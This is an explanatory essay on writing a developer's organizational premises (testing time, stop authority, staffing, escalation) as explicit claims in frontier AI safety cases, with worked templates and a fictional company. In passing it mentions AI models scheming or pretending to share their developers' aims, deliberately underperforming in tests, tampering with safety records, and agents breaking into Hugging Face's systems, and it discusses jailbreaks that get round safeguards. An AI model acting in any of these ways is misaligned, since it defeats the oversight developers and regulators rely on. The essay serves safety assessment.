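# Organizational premises as explicit claims in frontier AI safety cases

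## Safety cases and what they assume about the developer

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator, a customer or the company's own management uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases from the University of York, dates the method's formal introduction in Britain's nuclear industry to 1965. Regulations from 1992 require safety cases for offshore energy installations, and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes six decades of accepted use, covering systems from development to decommissioning.

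Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, dates mostly from 2024. Much of the work since then concerns what the model can do and how it behaves when testers try to trick it. But people at a company produce those findings and have to act on them, so a case can also fail because of the company. For example, the testers may have run out of time, or the safety team may have objected when nobody had to listen. Authors usually leave their assumptions about the company unstated. They could instead write them down as claims, attach evidence, and say in advance what would show the claims to be false.

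### Claims, arguments and evidence

The standard definition of a safety case, from the UK Ministry of Defence, is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which provides "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular operating environment. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) uses almost the same wording, which it took from the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI).

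A safety case covers a specific application and environment, which is easy to overlook. A case for a chatbot that answers questions in a browser does not cover the same model when it has access to a company's passwords and can run commands on its machines.

A system can be "safe" and still carry some risk. UK safety regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that the person who owns the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next reduction would grossly exceed its benefit. That person may then accept the remaining risk, and the safety case has to document the steps taken to reduce it.

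Suppose a developer wants to release a model through a chat service and has to argue that the model will not enable an unskilled person to break into a hospital's network. That is the top claim, a statement that can be true or false and needs support. The developer supports it with a narrower claim, that the model cannot carry out the steps of such a break-in even when an expert is using it. The evidence is a log of sixty attempts on practice networks, all of which failed.

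The log supports the claim only with an argument for why sixty failures on practice networks bear on a real hospital. The argument is that the practice networks were easier to break into than a hospital's, the testers were experts who tried hard to make the model succeed, and a model that fails the easier task with expert help will fail the harder one without it.

"Tried hard" is a statement about the testers. The developer has only asserted it, so it is an assumption, meaning a statement that a safety case takes as true without supporting it. If the developer attached the test schedule and the testers' own account of what they had no time to try, it would become a claim that a reader could dispute.

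Safety engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims appear as boxes called "goals", a "strategy" records how the author breaks a goal into smaller ones, and "solutions" at the bottom point to data or results. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. Their example for AI starts from the goal that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It then argues that the developer controls each of two hazards before, during and after deployment. One of these hazards is a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

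GSN marks assumptions with their own symbol, an oval labeled A, so a reader can quickly find the ones the author has stated, but not those left unstated. The other common notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), is built from the three elements in its name, and an assumption there can look like a claim with no argument or evidence beneath it.

A diagram can also omit the argument. Feakins and colleagues point to a CAE template for cyber risk from AISI researchers, in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack is connected to evidence with no argument between them. This is a serious gap here because a statement like "the testers tried hard" would have to appear in the argument.

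### Four premises about the developer

An organizational premise is something that must be true of the developer, rather than the model, for a safety case to hold. Four such premises concern testing time, stop authority, staffing and escalation. Any of them can be false even if every test result on file is accurate.

- The testers had enough time. The log truthfully records sixty failures, and the model would have succeeded at a sixty-first approach that nobody had a day left to try.
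- The safety team has stop authority, the recognized power to delay or halt training, internal use or release. The results correctly show a danger, and the product goes out on Thursday anyway because the people who found the danger could only advise.
- The people whose work the case relies on are in their posts. The tests show that human reviewers catch nine in ten of the model's harmful actions, and four of the six reviewers have since left.
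- There is a working escalation path, the route by which a warning from a person or a monitoring system reaches someone with stop authority. The monitor flags every staged theft of data in the tests, and in real use its alerts go to a mailbox that nobody opens at weekends.

These examples are invented, but real arrangements could also mislead a careless author. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A safety case that relied on the advisory group to block a release would assume the group has a power that the framework gives to someone else.

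A developer's staffing can change faster than its safety case is updated. The Next Web, in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), reported that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, after earlier dissolving two other safety groups, and that its head of safety left in July as the company folded safety work back into research. These changes don't show that any test was missed, but they do show how a commitment such as "the head of safety will review the results" can be left with nobody in the role to carry it out partway through a year.

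Two more terms describe how such a claim can fail. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from evidence to claim. If an outsider gets the released model to break into a hospital, that defeats the claim. If the logging software dropped every successful run, that defeats the evidence. An email in which a tester asks for six weeks and gets four days leaves the log untouched, but it defeats the step from the log to the claim, and most defeaters of organizational premises work in this last way. (There is a body of theory on how to weigh them.)

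An expiry trigger is a date, event or measured value, fixed in advance, at which a claim stops counting as supported until someone reviews it. The claim that six reviewers watch the model's actions might lapse when the number falls below five, when the team moves to another department, or on the first of March. Technical claims also need triggers, but organizational claims need them more because a company will change within a few months even if the model file it tested stays the same.

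AI researchers already have part of this idea. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed an early framework for AI safety cases that tied each case to a "deployment window". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, lists questions that still need research, including when and how developers should update a case after deployment.

### Whether such premises belong in the case

Not everyone agrees that claims about the developer belong in a safety case, at least for a highly capable system. Feakins and colleagues read *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) as implying that arguments about organizational and training culture are relevant only for "low-capability systems". They reply that one might argue the reverse. On that view, a more capable system is more likely to need a safe organization around it, because the system is opaque and the risks are catastrophic.

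This complaint is part of a broader one by the York researchers, who argue that AI researchers invoke the reputation of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power without adopting the methods. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, of which testing is only one step. In the typical AI safety case, they say, developers declare a model safe because they looked for problems just before release and found none. If they are right, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect the same in AI.

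The criticism of Hilton and colleagues needs careful treatment because it is an inference, and Feakins and colleagues themselves use the word "imply." The abstract of Hilton and colleagues' paper covers how safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers and which questions of method remain open. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper also discusses risk assessment and steps during development, but they find that discussion too brief.

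AISI, which published the paper, had earlier supported organizational arguments. In its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* (2024), it wrote that a full safety case for a current system would include "sociotechnical arguments", for example that the developer has an appropriate safety culture and that the relevant staff have the right knowledge and training. It left to future research what cases for higher-capability systems might look like. This seems to leave open whether those cases would also include organizational arguments, though it could be read as limiting such arguments to weaker systems.

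There are decent reasons for the restrictive view. Evidence about culture is soft, consisting of staff surveys, training records and interviews. A model able to deceive its testers could also deceive well-trained testers in a healthy culture, so the safety case for such a model should rest mainly on a technical argument.

One might also think that facts about the company belong in the developer's safety framework rather than in a safety case. The framework is the published policy in which a developer sets out the main risks and how it will measure and reduce them. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) presents safety cases as a way to carry out the plans in that framework. This suggests a sensible division, with company-wide policy in the framework and the analysis of each system in its own safety case.

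The first reason shows that organizational claims are not enough, but a safety case may still need them. Good culture cannot establish that a model is harmless, but the sixty failures in the hospital example are weak evidence if the testers had only four days.

Safety cases also seem likely to depend more on people as models become more capable. Feakins and colleagues suspect this too, but give the point one sentence and no evidence. While a model is weak, its developer can argue that it is unable to do the harm, and that argument hardly depends on who is on call. For a strong model, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm or that somebody would notice and step in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection that, if one of them fails, "alert us so we can intervene". This requires employees who are available and have permission to act.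 *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* adds that human oversight of an AI system suffers where staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the system's decisions.

The second reason, about the division of labour, is harder to dismiss, because it would be redundant to argue from scratch for every model that the company has a safety team. But a framework records only what a company intends to do. A safety case can cite the framework for the policy, but it must also include a claim, with evidence, that people followed that policy while testing the particular model.

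### Where practice stands

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines titled "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". OpenAI's *Research and releases* page lists their scope as technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. They do not cover using a model inside the company or releasing it to the public (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, 2026). OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

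Some of the guidelines are organizational premises, though they are not labelled as such. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), lists audits, dissents in the form of pre-mortems (staff imagine that a training run has gone wrong and work out why), rules for escalating incidents as they become more severe, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the approvers, so that veto power is not confined to one level of management. He thinks the whole list, if OpenAI carried it out, would be far ahead of current practice, but he doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

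Seven weeks later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), OpenAI wrote that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases" when describing how it had tightened its rules since July, when its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. This is consistent with OpenAI's September statement only if the safety cases now in use fall short of the goal it set then.

The November post also says that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. To turn this into a claim about stop authority, an author would have to find out when the group reviews those determinations and what happens if it objects.

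OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed limit on capability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

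The position of the other large developers is less clear. Feakins and colleagues say that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, but the Anthropic policy they cite dates from 2024. Anthropic described the sketches it published that year as outlines of arguments, not full cases, which it thought could run to hundreds of pages. It now uses documents called Risk Reports, and has promised that they will describe, among other things, how it checks its training data against the principles it has published for its models. A Risk Report amounts to a safety case if it argues from evidence to a stated claim, but not if it only collects findings.

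The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how providers of the most capable models, which the AI Act calls models "with systemic risk", can meet their duties under the Act to assess and reduce that risk. Signing the chapter is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind every provider of such a model on the EU market. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's account of how its practices line up with the Code.

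## How to find organizational premises and write them as claims

An author can find the organizational premises of a safety case by going through its evidence one item at a time. For each item, the author asks who had to do what, by when and with what authority, for it to be good evidence, and who must keep doing what in the coming months for it to remain good evidence. Each answer is a statement about the developer. The author then assumes the statement is false, leaves every test result unchanged, and checks whether any claim higher in the argument loses its support. If one does, the statement is a premise of the case, even if nobody had written it down.

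The log of sixty failed break-ins in the hospital example is good evidence only if somebody built practice networks that were easier to break into than a hospital's, the testers had enough days, and whoever kept the log was free to record a success. If the testers did not have enough days, the claim that the model cannot break in with an expert's help loses its support, and so does the claim about hospitals that rests on it. If the testers worked from home, no claim loses support, so the author can cross out any sentence about where they worked. The first question produces far more sentences than a safety case could hold, so the author negates each one and keeps only those whose negation would leave a claim without support.

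You can find other premises by asking what has to happen in the future. If the developer gives the model a web browser in March, somebody has to notice that the log describes a model without one and order new tests. If nobody has that job, the log will still describe the old version, not the one the company now sells.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), safety engineers apply a fixed list of prompts to every part of a design. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests doing the same to every claim, item of evidence and assumption in a safety case. It also suggests that the decision-maker list whatever they do not understand and mark whether the decision depends on it. A gap can stay if nothing depends on it, which is much the same filter as negation. The method is provisional. A team of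 four tried parts of it for twelve weeks on an imaginary company.

Barrett and colleagues' trial also suggests a quicker check: an author can imagine that another company has bought the model and ask which steps of the argument no longer hold. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 model could not cause severe harm inside Google by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of its own. Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse the case for RobotCorp, an invented maker of robots that work alongside people. One reason it did not transfer was that Google DeepMind had assumed a certain quality of oversight within Google, which a customer does not get with the model.

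### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose unacceptable cyber risk. (This is the template in which Feakins and colleagues found no argument between a claim and its evidence.) The template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer picks the easiest harmful scenarios and turns them into practice tasks, such as finding a string of text hidden in a target system. The developer then measures whether the model raises a weak attacker to the level of a stronger one.

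Nobody can write such tasks for attacks that nobody has thought of. The claim about novel attacks therefore depends on the developer monitoring the model and the wider threat, and having protocols for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline in an emergency. This means half of the inability argument depends on the developer's staff, though an inability argument should hardly depend on them at all.

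The emergency protocol depends on who can take the model offline, how fast, and with whose permission. Goemans and colleagues ask for a procedure and a technique, but do not say who may give the order. They list as a defeater that developers have strong incentives against shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market, and they leave the remedy to a full safety case. If nobody at the company can order a shutdown over the objections of the people selling the model, the protocol offers little protection and the claim about novel attacks fails. The protocol also fails for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

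On the conventional side, the hidden premise is that testers have enough time for elicitation, which means drawing the best performance out of the model with better prompts, tools and extra training. Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue until further effort brings diminishing returns, but don't say how many days to allow. A release date fixed in advance could cut that work short. The weaker attackers in the template have several weeks and up to $1,000, so a tester with four days has less time than the attacker he is imitating.

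The template does contain some evidence about the company: independent review of the test transcripts, and audits of the developer's governance that look at incentives and at who is responsible for what. Goemans and colleagues treat the audits as indirect support, and note that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

### The misuse-safeguards example

A developer whose model is already dangerous needs a different argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes a model that could help an amateur with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. Refusals, filters and account bans have to make getting that help too slow to be worth pursuing. A red team, people paid to get around the safeguards, measures how slow it is.

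The developer then turns the measurements into an estimate of yearly harm:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the damage from a success, *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of how long amateurs persist. Someone who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r/Q* days for *r* requests. Safeguards increase this to *r/Q + E(r)*, where *E(r)* is the time spent evading them. People then take longer to reach the same chance of success, and more of them give up first. The model's contribution to the risk is the total risk minus the risk that would exist without the model.

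That figure can change overnight if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for any request. The case therefore depends on the claim that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they simulated the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, three months passed before risk crossed the threshold. If the correction takes one month, somebody has about two months to notice the failure.

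The evidence for the one-month claim is the developer's own policy of responding within a month. The claim that the safeguards will stay in place also rests on the developer's policies, plus a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That judgement doesn't cover the developer itself, where an executive might remove the filters because they think the filters annoy too many customers. The judgement about outsiders also depends on information security, since a thief who copies the model can run it without the filters.

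The safeguards need regular work as well. The developer retrains the model and its filters on new jailbreaks every 24 hours, buys jailbreaks on black markets when an amateur could afford them, and has a person review the most serious incidents. This takes staff and money, but the case includes no claim about either.

Clymer and colleagues are much more careful about the red team than about the experts who judge whether the risk estimate is conservative. The developer hires red-team contractors for their record of evading safeguards, pays them a wage plus a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors hold no shares in the company, because shares would reward them for failing. For the experts' judgment, the only evidence given is "Expert assessment". By the same reasoning, shares could bias the experts too, so a reader would want to know whether they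 own any.

| Evidence | What people have to do | How much the case states | Claim that falls otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber template: test results | Keep testing until returns diminish | The standard, but no number of days | The model cannot raise a weak attacker's level |
| Cyber template: monitoring | Watch for new attacks and read what comes in | The monitoring, but not who staffs it | No risk from novel attacks |
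| Cyber template: emergency protocol | Order the model offline | The procedure, but not who may order it | No risk from novel attacks |
| Misuse example: red-team results | Try hard to beat the safeguards | Skills, pay, access and shareholdings | The evaluation is conservative |
| Misuse example: expert assessment | Judge without a stake in the release | Nothing about the experts' interests | The risk estimate is conservative |
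| Misuse example: response policy | Notice, decide and correct in time | The deadline, but not who decides | Risk stays below the threshold |

### Starting from a list instead

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) want developers to prove to a regulator that each major risk is below a set threshold, such as an illustrative 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons. Besides technical evidence, developers would submit evidence on information security, safety culture and emergency response. Wasil and colleagues do not claim that these three areas cover everything.

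A list can catch premises that the search misses. The search begins with evidence already in the case, so an author who has written nothing about theft may never ask about it. But Wasil and colleagues do not connect the evidence about the organization to particular claims about the model. If a company's score for safety culture dropped by a third, a reader could not tell which technical claim to stop believing. They suggest that a company might need "sufficiently high scores" from independent assessors, but do not say how high. The list works better as a check after the search.

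Their emergency plans go further than the protocol in the cyber template. Developers would alert government officials as well as their own leadership, and governments might have a "kill switch" for halting a dangerous experiment. Some of the authority to stop an experiment would then lie outside the company, so a safety case that relied on it would also need evidence about the government.

Culture is the hardest item on the list to turn into a claim. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns against treating safety culture as a component with a predictable effect on risk. Culture influences which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions. "We have a strong safety culture" is therefore a poor claim, and "our culture halves the risk" is worse. An author could instead make a narrower claim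 about culture that readers can check, such as that everyone who raised a safety concern in the past year received a written answer within ten days.

### When an assumption will do

Not every premise needs to be written as a claim. Goemans and colleagues leave several statements as assumptions without evidence. One is that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, which is true by definition. Another is that testers can miss a capability only if they put in too little effort or the model deliberately underperforms. Whether there are other reasons is a factual question that someone could investigate.

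Barrett and colleagues give some reason to distrust convenient assumptions. They took four simplifications from the Google DeepMind case, including the idea that oversight works as well on an AI as on a human employee, and asked whether each was close enough to the truth for RobotCorp's decision. They concluded that none was, so they treated three as defeaters for lack of evidence and replaced the fourth with new controls. The sample is small, and other reviewers might have been less strict.

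A premise can remain an assumption if it is true by definition, if no other claim would fail if it were false, or if it concerns something the developer can neither control nor find out. In the last case, the author should still write it down so that the reader can decide whether to accept it. A premise should become a claim when other claims depend on it and the developer could gather evidence about it. Most organizational premises should be claims, because they concern facts the developer can check, such as how many people are on its own rota.

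Each new claim is one more thing that has to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) needed 99.3% confidence in every part of a seven-part fragment of the cyber template to reach 95% overall. Leaving a premise as an assumption hides the doubt about it without removing it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that people from outside the developer search for weaknesses, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Likewise, whoever would have to supply the evidence should not decide alone which premises can go without it.

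### One argument for every model, or one for each

If a developer has a single alert post for all its models, it can write the argument that the post has enough staff once and cite it in each safety case. Rewriting the argument for every case would waste effort, and the copies would become inconsistent when somebody corrected one and forgot the rest. If the shared argument fails, every case that cites it fails too, as it should, because they all depend on the same post.

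A more serious problem is that a shared argument can be true for one model and false for the next. Responders who can handle 40 alerts a week may not be able to handle a model that generates 400. Other industries address this by stating the conditions under which a claim holds. Railway suppliers, for example, attach "safety application conditions" to their claims about a component, and the company that installs it has to meet them. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply such conditions to their customers. The same approach should work within a company. The argument about the alert post could hold for up to 60 alerts a week, for example, and each model's safety case would then have to show that its model doesn't exceed that limit.

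Each model's safety case should record the events specific to that model. An argument shared across cases can establish that the safety lead has the power to object, but whether she objected to a particular model belongs in that model's case.

### The parts of a claim

A usable organizational claim has six parts:

- The subject is the person, team or process that the claim is about.
- The measure is what somebody counts, including when the counting starts and stops.
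- The floor is the lowest value at which the claim still holds.
- The scope is the set of models and uses that the claim covers.
- The period is the time over which the count runs.
- The owner is the person who has to keep the claim true and report when it stops being true.

The one-month claim in the misuse example shows why the measure needs careful wording. Clymer and colleagues start the month when the developer identifies risk rising toward the threshold in their outline, but when it identifies risk above the threshold in the full case. The two wordings may mean the same thing, since the developer forecasts risk a month ahead. But a developer that took the second literally could spend a month above the threshold and still keep its promise.

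RobotCorp's top claim has most of the parts. RobotCorp claims that the probability of its coding agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Because the claim is about a risk, it sets a ceiling instead of a floor. Barrett and colleagues define unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The scope is every combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions in use during those months. After any update, the agent may only propose code until RobotCorp has checked the agent again. The claim has no named owner, and Barrett and colleagues list the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure as an open defeater.

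The safety case handles a lower-level claim better, because it would derive the share of harmful code that RobotCorp's reviewers must catch from the amount of risk allowed for that route to harm. Organizational floors should likewise be derived from the technical claims they support. A floor is no use if managers chose it because the company already meets it.

### Ranking the evidence

Suppose a developer claims that it corrects dangerous deployments within a month. A written policy is the weakest evidence, because it shows only what somebody intended. A record of what people did is better, such as the dates on which the company learned of its last five jailbreaks and fixed them. An unannounced exercise, in which the company plants a jailbreak and times the responders, is often better still. The best evidence comes from an independent observer who watches the exercise or reviews the records,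 because the developer produces all the other evidence and usually wants the release.

The order is not strict. If no jailbreak has ever been serious enough to justify withdrawing the model, there is no record of a withdrawal, and only an exercise can show whether the company could withdraw the model. For routine matters, such as the number of days between two dates, a complete record is better evidence than any exercise. A two-day visit by an outside observer may reveal less than a year of honest logs.

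Wasil and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency reviews nuclear plants. It sends teams of foreign experts who watch staff at work, read documents, conduct interviews and surveys, and examine how the plant's management has made past decisions. These reviews lead to recommended improvements. Wasil and colleagues add their own proposal that AI developers should have to pass similar reviews.

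By this ranking, both published cases offer weak evidence about their organizations. The cyber template relies on protocols for novel attacks, and the misuse example relies on policies for response time, though Clymer and colleagues recommend response drills in a footnote. Companies also seem to rely on documentation. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organizations, which found that few systematically check whether their documented controls match practice.

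Records are more vulnerable when the company uses AI agents for its own work. Barrett and colleagues point out that such an agent could tamper with the safety case itself or damage it by mistake, so they specify that RobotCorp's agent cannot write to the record linking each code change to an approved request. Anyone relying on a log should check who can edit it, including whether the model under assessment can.

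### What the published frameworks contain

A safety case author looking for evidence will probably start with the company's safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks for the organization SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, that cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They published each company's score on each criterion, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

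Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion. On governance alone it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap of the four areas. Good governance commitments evidently exist, but most companies have not adopted them.

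Some of the scores bear directly on organizational premises. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, though Anthropic received 75% and G42, Cohere and Microsoft received 25% each. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is not clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. A safety case author needs that information to make a claim about stop authority.

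These scores rate documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice, that they scored whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. A company with 0% on internal audit may have excellent auditors whom its framework never mentions. The criteria also come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who was one of the graders, and other criteria would give different percentages. Still, for many organizational premises the framework will not contain even a written policy, and the safety case author will have to ask colleagues for one.

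### A fictional developer

Larkmoor is an invented company that sells access to one frontier model and also uses it internally to write code. A monitoring system watches what the model does and sorts its alerts by severity. The first draft of Larkmoor's safety case has four reassuring sentences about the company, and a reviewer has replaced each with a claim. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, and the final checkpoint is the copy that Larkmoor intends to release.)

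| First draft | Claim |
|---|---|
| "The model underwent extensive testing before release." | 1. At least 20 working days pass between the final checkpoint and the release decision. |
| "The safety team plays a central role in release decisions." | 2. The safety lead can hold a release, and only the board can overrule her, in writing. |
| "We maintain a well-resourced monitoring team." | 3. Five trained responders staff one round-the-clock alert post. |
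| "Serious alerts are escalated promptly." | 4. 95% of top-severity alerts reach someone with stop authority within 30 minutes. |

Larkmoor could defend the first-draft sentences whatever happened. For example, two days of testing might be extensive by somebody's standards. By contrast, the first claim is false if the release decision comes after 19 working days, without any argument over the word "extensive". The reviewer then writes out the parts.

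| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The release process | The safety lead | The alert post | The escalation path |
| Measure | Working days from final checkpoint to decision | Holds that stand unless the board overrules them in writing | Trained responders on the rota | Share of top-severity alerts that arrive within 30 minutes |
| Floor | 20 | All of them | 5 | 95% |
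| Scope | Every public release | Every public release | All models in use | All models in use |
| Period | Each release | Each release | Every week | Each quarter |
| Owner | Head of testing | Chair of the board | Head of operations | Head of operations |

The first claim goes into the safety case for each release. The other three can go into a shared argument, and each release then needs a record of whether the safety lead imposed a hold and, if so, what happened to it.

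Precise wording also shows what Larkmoor has not claimed. The second claim lets the safety lead hold a release, but it gives her no power over training or over the model's use inside the company. This is a problem for the fourth claim, because holding a release does not help when an alert arrives at three in the morning about a model that is already running. Larkmoor therefore has to name somebody who can switch the model off.

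The numbers also need work. Only the third has an obvious basis, since a week has 168 hours and five people sharing one post work 33.6 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Larkmoor still has to derive the other floors from its technical claims. In a quarter with 19 or fewer top-severity alerts, a single late one also breaches the 95% floor.

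## Claims about testing time

Larkmoor's first claim was that at least 20 working days pass between the final checkpoint and the release decision. This claim could be true even if the model were hardly tested. Suppose the testers wait eight days for working accounts, lose a few more to a broken practice network, and receive a new version of the model with different filters at the end of day 15. Twenty working days still pass, but the testers have at most five of them to test the version that customers will get.

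### Start, end and object

A count of testing days supports a safety case only if the author has specified when the count starts, when it ends, and exactly what the testers had access to.

Testing time should be counted from when the testers can run their tests, which may be well after the checkpoint is saved. It also matters whether the tests exist by then. Testers who built and debugged their tests on an earlier checkpoint can spend the whole period running them and reading the results, while testers with a new kind of test may spend half of it getting the test to work.

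The end of the testing period is hard to fix because a company may release a model in stages. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, and planned general availability for the following weeks. OpenAI's later announcement described "our most extensive evaluation period yet" before general availability, and some of the work it described took place during the preview. A count that runs to general availability can therefore include days when outsiders already had the model. The release decision is a better end point, since results that arrive after it cannot have affected it. If staff use the model before release, testing before that internal use needs its own count, ending on the day the use begins.

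A claim about testing time is a claim about a particular checkpoint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Days spent testing the final checkpoint don't support a claim about internal use, and testing an early checkpoint adds little support for a claim about the product.

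The system being tested also includes the safeguards. Testers need a version with as few refusals and filters as possible to learn what the model can do, because refusals hide capabilities. They also need the exact filters that customers will meet to learn whether the safeguards work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual guardrails. If a developer finishes its filters a week before release, the people testing those filters have five working days, even if other testers have longer.

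A reader should also ask whether managers chose the release date before the testers wrote their plan. Suppose Larkmoor announces a launch for 30 June and expects training to end on 1 June. If training ends two weeks late and the launch date doesn't change, the testers lose about half their time. Companies have ordinary reasons to fix dates early, and a fixed date doesn't prove that anyone cut a test. But the safety case should record when managers set the date, when the testers wrote their plan, and whether the launch moved when training slipped.

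### What the EU Code requires

EU guidance contains a figure similar to Larkmoor's 20 working days. Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires companies that sign the Code to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. Under the appendix, "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

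That sentence begins with "For example", so the figure is an illustration, not a fixed minimum. A developer that tested for 12 days could still say it had followed the Code, though it would presumably have to explain why its tests needed less time than most. The 20 days also include design and analysis, so testers may run the model for fewer than 20 days. The appendix does not specify which checkpoint the testers must have or when the count begins, which leaves those choices to whoever writes the safety case.

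Appendix 3.5 uses the same number differently, giving a public call that stays open for 20 business days as an example of how a company might search for outside evaluators.

Time is only one of the resources that the Code requires, and the others affect how much a day is worth:

- Compute budgets must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
- Engineers must be available to look through the results for software bugs and refusals that make the model seem weaker than it is.
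- Access should include, where appropriate, the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Information should include, where appropriate, the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results.

Testers must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the risk scenario could. An author can therefore calculate how many days of testing are needed by taking the time those attackers have (several weeks in the cyber template) and subtracting the time the testers save through their skill and computing power.

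The Code requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources on the same terms. A developer is excused from using outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed, which requires, among other things, benchmark scores no higher than the older model's. It is also excused if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

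These rules apply to the full assessment that a developer carries out at least before it puts a model on the EU market. Between full assessments, Samwald and colleagues allow "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, that need not meet the appendix's requirements. An author who counts days spent on these evaluations toward the total testing time is therefore mixing two standards of testing.

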